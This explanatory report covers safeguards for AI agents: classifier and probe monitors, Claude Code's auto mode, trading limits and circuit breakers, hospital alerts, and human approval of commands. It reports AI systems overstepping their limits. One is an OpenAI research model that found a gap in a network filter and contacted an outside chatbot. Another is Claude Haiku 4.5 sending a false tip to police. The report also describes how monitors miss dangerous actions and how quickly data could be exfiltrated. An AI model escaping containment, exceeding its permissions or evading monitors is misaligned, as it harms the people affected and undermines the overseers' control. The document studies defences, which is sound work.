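*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that were deliberately vague about how far the agent could go. Project edits that bypassed the classifier made up 36.8 percent of the agent's changes, and the system missed 81 percent of the dangerous changes overall. Those tasks were much harder than ordinary work, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent.

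Anthropic has since based the boundary between checked and unchecked actions more closely on stakes. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a documentation page, edits to a list of protected locations now go to the classifier even if a user's rule would allow them. When the agent saves changes to the project's history or uploads them, the classifier also checks whether they would leak secrets once they run. The agent can still edit quickly, and the check comes before the change spreads. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, whereas Microsoft's Copilot Studio allows it by default.

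Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another change based on stakes. Sending code or secrets to an outsider is now among the actions the classifier should never approve, even if the user seems to have asked for it. A user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Anthropic also gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then fell from 12 to 7 percent. These attacks differ from the 52 real cases, so the drop doesn't show whether the 17 percent miss rate on those cases has improved. Although auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than human approvers did in Anthropic's August comparison, the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

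Another team could take this further by limiting what the second stage may approve according to the stakes. That stage could release a flagged command that affects only a test folder, but a person would decide on a flagged command that affects the live database. Flagged commands to the live database should be rare enough that waiting for a person would add little delay overall.

### Cheaper first stages

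The first stage has to examine everything, so it can use most of the check's compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage check built at Anthropic to stop people from tricking Claude into helping with weapons. In one version, the first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second. It sent only 10 percent of conversations to the second stage but used 77 percent of the system's compute.

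The researchers then replaced it with a probe that reads Claude's activations. The probe forwarded about 5.5 percent of conversations. The version with two language models added 27.8 percent as much computing as Anthropic's previous system did, and the version with the probe added 3.5 percent as much. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe version flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal.

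There is also weak evidence that the new system was harder to defeat. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the version with two language models. At that version's rate, they would have expected to find only 1.7. It is clearer that the new system was no worse, and it cost a fraction as much to run.

The probe's mistakes also differed more from the language model's than a second language model's did. *Agentic Security* calls for this kind of difference, and the researchers used it by averaging the two scores. With averaging, a strong warning from the probe still counts after the language model has looked at the conversation, whereas in auto mode the second stage's verdict replaces the first's.

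Researchers at Google DeepMind let the probe decide clear cases, whether attacks or harmless requests, and asked a language model only about the uncertain ones. One combination of the two made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. This approach saves time on both kinds of clear case, but nothing rechecks the probe's answer when it is confidently wrong.

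*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found a serious case of that with an even simpler first stage, which classifies requests by the words they contain. On familiar attacks, it scored 0.968 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines recall with the share of flagged items that are harmful. A small language model scored 0.974 but cost $13.54 per million requests, compared with $2.77 for the simple classifier. On unfamiliar attacks, the simple classifier often labeled harmful requests safe with high confidence, so they never reached the second stage. A team can check for this problem by sending a random sample of cleared requests to the second stage.

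A newer probe did better than Kimi K3, a general large language model, at spotting misuse in recorded agent sessions. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained the probe to recognize when an agent is helping with a cyberattack. They divided the sessions into short passages and set each monitor to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions in a calibration set. The probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, and Kimi K3 caught 72.7 percent. With the limit at 1 percent, the probe caught 65.0 percent and Kimi K3 caught 27.7 percent. Kimi K3 had no special training for the task. It did better than the probe on single requests when the researchers allowed few false alarms.

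The probe was also fast enough to serve as a blocking check. In a speed test, the system released each piece of text only after the probe had scored it. With 64 users at once and no additional hardware, the typical wait for the first word rose by 97 milliseconds, from 288 to 385, so a check like this would fit within a response-time budget of 200 milliseconds. With an extra processor for the probe, the system's total output fell by 0.6 percent. The probe raised false alarms in 0.56 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions.

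Each of these probes depends on the internal workings of a particular version of a model, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out. A team that updates its model therefore has to test the probe again before relying on the old recall figure.

Even a probe that checks every word can alert too late to stop the first harmful step. In Alfano and colleagues' test, the probe first alerted after the first harmful passage in 28 percent of harmful sessions, and it never alerted in another 6 percent. So an agent that can make payments would still need a separate blocking check on each payment.

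## Fixed limits and automatic pauses: what trading shows

Some high-stakes actions happen too fast for a person, or even a second model, to examine each one first. Stock traders have dealt with this problem for years. Their computers can place an order in under a millisecond, and a mistaken order can cost millions of dollars. Regulators and exchanges use simple limits that every order must meet and automatic pauses when prices move faster than people can follow.

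### Orders that no broker had checked

Most investors can't send orders to a stock exchange themselves, so they go through a broker, which is legally responsible for all trading under its name. Normally the order passes through the broker's computers, which takes time. Before 2010, some brokers let their fastest customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier. Traders called this *naked access* if nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange.

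Speed was a large part of the appeal, though customers could also save on fees and keep their trading strategies confidential. The broker might not know what its customers were trading and had no way to stop them. Some brokers relied on their customers' assurances that they had their own checks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, cited estimates of the practice in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*. One research firm put naked access at 38 percent of average daily volume, and a broker gave a range of 10 to 38 percent.

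The SEC calculated what a fault on such a route could do. Suppose a program that places 1,000 orders a second starts repeating itself, each order is for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes:

$$1{,}000 \times 120 \text{ s} = 120{,}000 \text{ orders}, \qquad 120{,}000 \times 300 \times \$20 = \$720 \text{ million}$$

Smaller accidents had already happened. In September 2008, mistaken orders from one firm briefly cut Google's share price by as much as 93 percent.

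The SEC (2010) ended naked access by requiring blocking checks on every order. Before an order reaches the exchange, the broker's system has to stop it if:

- it would take the customer or the broker past a preset limit on credit or capital;
- it looks like a mistake, for instance because its price is far from the current one;
- it breaks a rule that applies before an order is placed, or the customer may not trade that security.

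The broker must also restrict the system to authorized people and immediately report each completed trade to its surveillance staff. It must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

Almost all of the 47 letters the SEC received supported the rule's aim, but several asked for changes. Some firms wanted to leave the checks to the customer, who knows its own trading best. The SEC insisted that the broker keep direct and exclusive control, because a customer in a hurry has a reason to loosen the checks. But it let brokers hand specific checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and is better placed to run them. Brokers that only forward orders from one exchange to another are exempt from most of the rule, though they still have to check for mistaken orders.

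The other objection was that checking orders adds latency, so a firm whose broker runs the checks may lose a race to buy the same shares. The SEC responded by applying the same standard to every broker, so none could win customers by skipping the check. A company deploying AI agents can do the same among its own teams. If every team must use the same payment limit, none can make its agent look faster by leaving the limit out.

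The checks also got faster. Brokers and their suppliers moved many of them from ordinary software to programmable chips, which can compare an order with its limits in less than a microsecond. The checks can run this fast because they only compare a few numbers and don't involve working out why anyone is placing the order.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London accidentally sold $1.4 billion of shares. The UK has its own rules against mistaken orders, and two of its regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe a system with many checks, several of which worked.

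The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had one field for value and another for the number of units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,000, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader did check the total, but in a field that depended on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the software multiplied the number of units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and continued. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

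A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Of these warnings, 65 came from *hard blocks*, which the trader couldn't dismiss, and the rest came from *soft blocks*, which the trader could dismiss. A soft block on the total value should have given the clearest warning, but because the feed was down, its message showed only that the value couldn't be found. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. People who see many warnings often *override* them, meaning they go ahead despite the warnings, without reading them. A final box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

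The table follows the basket through Citigroup's systems.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

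The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value. But they applied to each order separately and cancelled only orders for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares, so the other 291 orders went ahead. The 58 orders above those limits were strong evidence that something was wrong with the whole basket. A better rule would have held the whole basket as soon as one order hit a hard block.

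Citigroup introduced a hard block on a basket's total value in New York in 2013 but had never added it in London. The FCA found that this block alone would have prevented the incident. Another hard block compared each order with the normal daily trading volume. In London, it applied only to orders sent directly to an exchange, and this basket went through a trading algorithm. The FCA found that this second block, had it applied, would also have cancelled the whole basket.

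A third control suspended trading in a share whose price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody reviewed the setting for two years. At 5 percent, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

The sales coincided with a fall in European share prices, and within five minutes one index of large European companies was just over 4 percent below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million. Within two weeks, the bank had added a $4 billion limit on baskets in London, cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million, and put the price threshold back to 5 percent.

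### Were the checks too simple?

The limits of what a check can do in a microsecond don't explain the Citigroup error. The missing block only had to compare one total with one number, which is about as simple as a check can be. There was also time for a slower check. The trader spent about two minutes between entering the basket and sending it, so even a check lasting several seconds would have caused no trouble.

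Firms usually seem to go wrong in where they apply limits and how high they set them. *Market Access Rule* lists problems that FINRA, which supervises US brokers, finds in its inspections. Some firms set limits too high for their kind of business, and others leave certain types of order out of the checks. Some have no procedure to ensure that temporary increases in limits end. Some run several control systems and never add up a customer's activity across them. Firms can fix most of these faults without slowing their checks.

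Simple limits catch only large errors. Citigroup's new limit of $4 billion is almost 70 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell, so a mistaken basket of $3 billion would get past it, although the other controls might stop some of the orders. Simple limits also can't detect market manipulation, because each order may look ordinary and only the pattern reveals it. FINRA expects brokers to look for manipulation by reviewing trades afterwards.

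### Fixed limits for an AI agent

The invented online shop could set a hard daily limit on the refunds its agents pay. Suppose the most it has ever correctly refunded in one day is $8,000. A limit of $20,000 would rarely get in the way, and the check would take no noticeable time. The limit would stop a fault that made refunds ten times too large, but not one that paid every customer double.

The trading cases suggest how to set up the refund limit. It should cover refunds from chat, phone, email and the nightly job together, because four separate $20,000 limits would allow $80,000. It should run in the payment system, where the agent can't change it, just as the SEC requires the broker to control the checks. If the shop raises the limit for a holiday sale, the increase should expire automatically. If the payment system can't find the day's total, it should refuse the refund, unlike Citigroup's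 screens, which kept running without the data they needed and showed the trader a reassuring number.

FINRA also recommends that firms write down how to decide on an order stopped by a soft block, have the employee who releases it record the reason, and have a supervisor review those reasons later. The shop could do the same when an employee approves a refund above the usual amount. The review would come too late to stop that payment, but it could show that employees are approving refunds carelessly.

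Fixed limits suit actions whose harm grows with a number, such as money paid, files deleted or messages sent. They are much less useful against harm from a message's content. A limit of 50 emails an hour caps how many people an agent can reach by mistake, but the first email could still contain someone's medical history.

### Pausing the whole market

The market as a whole can malfunction even when each order passes its checks. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5 percent within minutes and soon recovered. Human supervisors can't work out what is happening that quickly, so exchanges also have automatic pauses.

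A *market-wide circuit breaker* stops trading in all US shares when a broad index, the S&P 500, falls too far below its previous close. Exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987 and have used the current thresholds since 2013.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7 percent | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13 percent | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
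| 20 percent | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The two shorter pauses don't apply after 3:25 p.m., when the market is about to close anyway.

A second system sets a *price band* around each individual share's average price over the previous five minutes and blocks trades outside it. The band is usually 5 percent either way for large companies, and it is 10 percent for most smaller ones. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A brief spike therefore blocks only a few trades, and trading pauses only if the move lasts.

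On 24 August 2015, these pauses themselves caused trouble. Prices fell sharply at the opening, though not by the 7 percent needed to stop the whole market. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds were *exchange-traded funds*, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but with some of those shares paused, they couldn't tell what the funds were worth. Many traders stopped trading the funds, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. The exchanges later changed how trading restarts, so that a pause can last longer if buyers and sellers are still badly out of balance.

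The market-wide breaker worked better in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the US. Trading stopped at the 7 percent threshold on four days, the first market-wide halts since 1997. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But its members helped run the system they were judging, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without the halts. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, so a pause doesn't guarantee a recovery. However, the index never reached the next threshold, 13 percent.

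### Do people rush to act before a pause?

A trader who expects a trading halt may sell early to avoid being stuck, which pushes prices toward the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) used a mathematical model to show that this could happen.

China's experience in January 2016 looks like an example. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January, prices fell 5 percent soon after the opening. When trading resumed, they fell the other two points within a minute or two. Regulators suspended the system that evening, four days after its launch. The thresholds were so close that anyone who wanted to sell after the first pause had reason to hurry. The US thresholds are six points apart, which may be why nothing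 similar happened in March 2020. But bad news could also have driven the Chinese selling, so the case doesn't prove that the breaker caused it.

Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, compared how US shares behaved around pauses and in similar periods without them. Pauses helped traders find a new price, but prices then swung more than before, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. This evidence suggests that the pauses gave people time to take in what had happened but didn't calm them down.

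An AI agent needs that second benefit more than the first. Suppose the shop's agents normally pay four refunds a minute, and the shop pauses all refunds if the number reaches 20. If a fault makes an agent pay 50 refunds of $100 every minute, the pause limits the loss to:

$$20 \times \$100 = \$2{,}000$$

If an employee noticed after ten minutes, the loss would be $50,000. A busy morning after a faulty delivery might also trigger the pause, and some customers would then wait for their money while someone investigated. Claude Code similarly stops for the user after three blocked actions in a row.

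The events of August 2015 show why the shop should consider what else depends on a paused agent. If it stops refunds but leaves the delivery agent running, that agent may take a missing refund to mean that the customer wants a replacement and send a second parcel. A pause should also last until someone finds the cause, since the fault may still be there after a fixed number of minutes. The magnet effect is a smaller worry because an agent usually has no reason to fear a pause, but employees who know that a system will freeze at a certain volume may push their own requests through first.

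### When a late check still protects

A pause, like any late check, helps only if it takes effect before the damage is done. Measured from the moment the harmful action begins, the condition is:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $t_{\text{notice}}$ is the time until a person or system recognizes the problem and decides to act, $t_{\text{stop}}$ is the time until the action has actually stopped, and $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time until the harm can no longer be undone.

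The Citigroup trader noticed the error after about ten minutes, when a separate screen showed a large and growing position that shouldn't have been there. Cancelling took several attempts and more than three minutes. But the trading algorithm was spreading the orders over the whole day to avoid moving the price, so nearly all of the basket was still unsold by then. If the algorithm had sold faster, the loss would probably have been many times larger.

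The staff responsible for spotting the problem did worse. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market had dropped. A second team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had fixed it.

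An earlier mistake at Citigroup shows that $t_{\text{harm}}$ can be a fixed clock time. In May 2018, the company was supposed to buy and sell the same large block of shares in an exchange's closing auction, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both as too big. According to the PRA, the monitoring software listed alerts without ranking them by size or urgency, and nobody saw the alert about the sale until the auction had closed. By then, staff had resubmitted part of the purchase, which went through with no sale to offset it, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. A team that monitors AI agents could avoid this by listing the alerts with the least time left first.

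#### OpenAI's monitoring of its own models

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives target response times for when one of its models misbehaves during training or testing. Probes run at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger models, which examine what the model has done. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this system detecting something. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't be sure, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

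Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default. But the two periods can total an hour, not counting the time before the system detects the problem. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 720 more actions in that hour.

Whether an hour is short enough depends on the harm. Suppose a model tries to copy a secret file of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, to an outside computer. Over a connection that carries 100 million bits a second, the copy takes:

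$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{8}} = 80{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 22 \text{ hours}$$

A response within an hour would stop the copy with about 95 percent of the file still inside. Over a connection 100 times as fast, the copy would take 13 minutes and finish well before the hour was up. A company can therefore make the same monitoring more effective by limiting how fast data can leave. Such a limit doesn't protect a password, which is short enough to send in a single message.

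OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI didn't reveal how much of its total computing it monitors. If it monitored a tenth, the monitoring would add 2 percent to the total. Whatever the share, the system uses much more computing power than a probe alone, because it also runs large models to investigate what the probes flag.

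A month later, on 20 September, an incident tested the arrangement. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the alert came within 15 minutes, half the target time, and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Then the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

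OpenAI has since shortened that part. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how. Before a model can produce more output, the software that runs it must confirm that its job still has permission. Once someone marks the job as stopped, the software refuses the next request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of looking them up at every request. If Control Room itself fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request. The system covers all research work on OpenAI's most advanced models, while the company's public services have separate controls.

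With a working 35-second halt, OpenAI could have stopped the September run in less than 19 minutes if the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately decided to stop it. But the model had already sent its first message by the time of the alert. The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to halt the run. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes how a warning can go through four automated layers before people respond, and each layer takes time. Refusing further output also doesn't recall a command the model has already given to another program.

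The halt therefore helps most against harm that builds up over minutes or hours. For harm that is complete in seconds, OpenAI needs measures that act in advance. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, includes isolated test environments and blocking safeguards alongside the monitoring.

#### A false tip to the police

It can also take a long time to notice that an AI has done something wrong. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model sent the tip in July, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

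A false tip does harm when a detective spends time on it or questions an innocent person, which might be a day or a week after a model submits it. A company that noticed within an hour could phone the police and withdraw the tip. After two months there was nothing left to stop, and a 35-second halt would have made no difference. The tip did little damage because the police had marked it as spam. Anthropic had no control over that, and a more convincing tip might have done more harm.

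### Buying time before the harm

A company that can't notice or stop a mistake any faster can still delay the harm. The simplest way is to hold outgoing messages for a while. Gmail, for example, can wait up to 30 seconds before sending an email so that the person who wrote it can cancel it.

Suppose the shop's second model needs 5 seconds to read an email, another monitor needs up to 60 seconds to compare it with the agent's other recent emails, and a halt takes up to 35 seconds:

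$$5 + 60 + 35 = 100 \text{ s}$$

Holding every email for two minutes would turn the shop's two late checks into blocking ones, because both could finish and the halt could take effect before any email goes out. Few customers would notice the delay, because the agent can confirm the same information in the chat immediately. Login codes can't wait two minutes, but the shop can send them from a fixed template with no room for personal data.

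Refunds offer even more time. A customer in a live chat wants to know that the money is coming, but the bank transfer can wait until the evening. The agent can answer at once, and the shop has until then to find and cancel a wrong payment. Before looking for a faster check, a team should ask which part of an action has to be immediate.

For deletions, the equivalent is to move files to a holding area and erase them after, say, 30 days. The customer database that scored a 4 for stakes would then be recoverable for a month, provided the agent can't empty the holding area itself. The shop still has to notice the deletion within that month. Somebody would miss the whole database within minutes, but might not miss a few warranty records that nobody opens until a customer makes a claim. Privacy law may also require the shop to erase a customer's data permanently on request, so it can't keep everything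 there indefinitely.

Holding an action does no good if nothing examines it in the meantime. A two-minute queue that nothing checks sends the same wrong emails two minutes later. If the shop halts its agent after finding a fault, it must also freeze the queue, or the emails already waiting will still go out.

### Where the comparison with trading fails

A halted stock market can reopen with the same people owning the same shares. Exchanges can also cancel trades that were clearly mistakes, as they did in January 2010 after mistaken trades drove down the price of the chip designer Rambus by about 35 percent. Nobody can undo a message that way. If the shop's agent emails a customer's address to a violent former partner, the former partner will still know the address after the shop halts the agent, apologizes and warns the customer.

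A market-wide halt also stops everyone at once, so no trader gains an advantage from it. Pausing an AI agent stops only one side, so if the shop pauses the security agent that was cutting off an attacker, the attacker carries on. The shop needs to decide in advance what keeps running when an agent like that is paused, such as the blocks already in place.

Exchanges also have an easier measurement to make. An exchange always knows a share's price, and a 7 percent fall means the same thing every day. The shop can count refunds and emails, but it has no figure that rises when an agent becomes subtly wrong about which customer it is talking to.

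## When to ask a person: hospital alerts and coding agents

A person might notice that an agent has confused two customers even when the counts of refunds and emails look normal. Many companies therefore require a person to approve an agent's riskiest actions. Human approval is the slowest check, and people often assume it is also the strongest. Hospital alerts provide more than twenty years of evidence on how people respond to similar requests, and several 2026 studies examine people who supervise AI agents.

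### How a prescribing alert works

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software compares it with the patient's other drugs and known allergies. If two drugs could be dangerous together, an alert appears before the order goes through. The alert is usually a soft block, which means the doctor can cancel the order or override the alert.

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, describe the system at clinics affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. It had about 5,000 rules about pairs of drugs, at three levels:

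| Level | Danger | What the prescriber has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life-threatening | Stop one of the drugs (a hard block) |
| 2 | Likely to cause serious injury | Cancel the order, or override the alert and choose a reason |
| 3 | Less serious | Nothing, because the notice doesn't interrupt |

Doctors override a large share of alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 percent. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020.

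An override need not be a mistake, so these doctors are not necessarily as careless as the Citigroup trader who dismissed hundreds of warnings unread. The patient may have taken both drugs safely before, or the doctor may plan to watch for side effects with blood tests. Slight and colleagues examined 496 overrides of level 2 alerts and judged 68.2 percent of them appropriate. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the share may differ among other prescribers.

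The remaining 158 overrides put patients at risk of harm such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. An override rate counts these together with the justified ones, so a manager who sees only the rate can't tell whether the staff are careless or the alerts are poor.

In 121 of the justified overrides, the prescriber had chosen the reason "will monitor as recommended", but the records showed that monitoring in only 43 cases. Software that accepts this reason could order the blood test itself. Likewise, if an employee at the invented online shop approves a refund on condition that the parcel is returned, the software should check that it is.

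When many alerts require no prompt action, doctors have little reason to read the next one. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The others were irrelevant or concerned a risk that someone was already managing.

### Grading alerts by severity

A hospital can make its serious alerts harder to dismiss and its minor ones less intrusive. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts from one year at two teaching hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. One hospital graded its alerts by severity and the other didn't.

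| Alerts that doctors accepted | Graded hospital | Ungraded hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The graded hospital used a hard block for its most severe alerts, which gave doctors no way to continue with the order, so the 100 percent doesn't show that they paid more attention. These alerts were also rare, making up 0.2 percent of the hospital's alerts, or about 64 out of 31,876, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin’ the Web* (2009).

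The moderately severe alerts are a fairer test, because doctors at both hospitals could override them. Acceptance was almost three times as high at the graded hospital. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide from a US health agency's meeting, suggests that doctors there were less tired of alerts because fewer interrupted their work.

Comparing two sites can't establish whether grading caused the difference. The hospitals may also have differed in their doctors, patients and screens, and the figures compare them in the same year instead of following one hospital before and after a change. Even if grading was the cause, the comparison wouldn't show whether clearer labels or fewer interruptions made the difference. It also measured changed orders, not whether patients avoided harm.

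Grading alerts by severity does little good if most of the severe ones are false. University Hospitals Leuven, in Belgium, has a special alert for "very severe" drug interactions. To override it, a doctor must type a reason and enter a password. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors still overrode 88.2 percent of the 38,409 such alerts in two years.

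About half of these alerts involved two drugs that prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding when taken together. The software looked seven days back and seven days ahead, so it also raised an alert when a doctor replaced one drug with the other. The severity rating was right for patients taking both drugs, but when pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of such alerts, they found only 88 in which the patient was still on both.

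The pharmacists reviewed overrides after the fact and caught some real problems. Out of 14,320 overrides of very severe alerts, they recommended a change in 453, and doctors accepted 79 percent of those recommendations. A late check can work here because a doctor can often stop a drug before it does harm.

### A hard block in a randomized trial

If doctors override soft blocks, a hospital might use hard ones instead. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues tested this on orders that combined the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding much more likely. Their alert, which Penn Medicine describes as a "nearly hard stop", blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

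The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals either to the new block or to the usual check by a pharmacist. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician didn't order the drug again within ten minutes. Clinicians facing the block responded this way to 57.2 percent of 194 alerts, and the others to 13.5 percent of 148 alerts. The block therefore prevented about 85 more orders than the usual check would have:

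$$(0.572 - 0.135) \times 194 \approx 85$$

The university's ethics board ended the trial early, after six months, because four patients in the group with the block had received treatment late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. The People's Pharmacy's *Safer prescribing still elusive*, a consumer health column, says patients waited up to three days. None of the four came to harm, but the hospitals abandoned the block, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016).

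The same board had at first rejected the trial because its members thought the block was so obviously better that leaving some patients with the usual check would be unethical.

The block prevented 85 orders and caused four delays, but the trial counted orders rather than cases of bleeding, so it can't show whether the block prevented more harm than it caused. Some of the 85 orders may also have been right, because certain patients, including some with HIV, need both drugs. The block slowed those orders too, so patients whose doctors had good reason to prescribe both drugs also faced delays.

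Because this trial assigned the block at random, it gives much stronger evidence than the comparison of two hospitals about whether a block changes what doctors do. Most trials of alerts could be more rigorous. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that only 2 of 13 randomized trials concealed the next group assignment from the people enrolling participants.

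### How often people catch a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on people who approve a coding agent's commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment, where the agent asked them for permission to run commands. Once in each session, the text of a request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

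The testers blocked 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. The classifier in auto mode, which replaces these approvals, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The published totals show how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

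If a person had rechecked everything the classifier allowed, the number of blocked commands would have risen only from 937 to 943. The testers caught 5 percent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15 percent of those it caught. Commands that were hard for the classifier to catch seem to have been hard for people too, which makes people a weak second check for this kind of danger. People might do better if the classifier sent them only a few doubtful cases, because they wouldn't have spent the session approving harmless ones.

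The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but the later figure may also include more people who approve requests without reading them, because they reach the fiftieth request sooner.

The testers may have been less careful than developers are at work, because their own files weren't at risk. They may also have been more careful, because they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Each tester saw only one planted dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is fairly realistic. One such command for each of 1,053 testers is enough to put the average between about 12 and 16 percent, but it doesn't show how much individuals differ.

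Anthropic also makes the classifier that did better in the comparison. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The 0.4 percent false-positive rate in Anthropic's March test suggests that the classifier is more selective than that, but a full comparison would also count the harmless commands that each side stopped. Testing only clearly dangerous commands may also favor the classifier. In March, most of the misses that Anthropic examined occurred because the classifier misjudged what the user had authorized, which the user is better placed to know.

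Data from real work supports the experiment's result. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for risky work.

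### Why people did better in other experiments

People stopped far more unwanted actions in two other experiments from 2026. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected each action, another relied on an AI reviewer, and a third set rules in advance. Judging by Yan's figures, the people reviewing each action stopped about 60 percent of the unwanted actions, the AI reviewer about 54 percent, and the rules about 40 percent.

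*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The table compares the study's results for ordinary approval requests with Anthropic's.

| Experiment | Bad requests each person saw | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving each action | 7 of 18 | About 60% |
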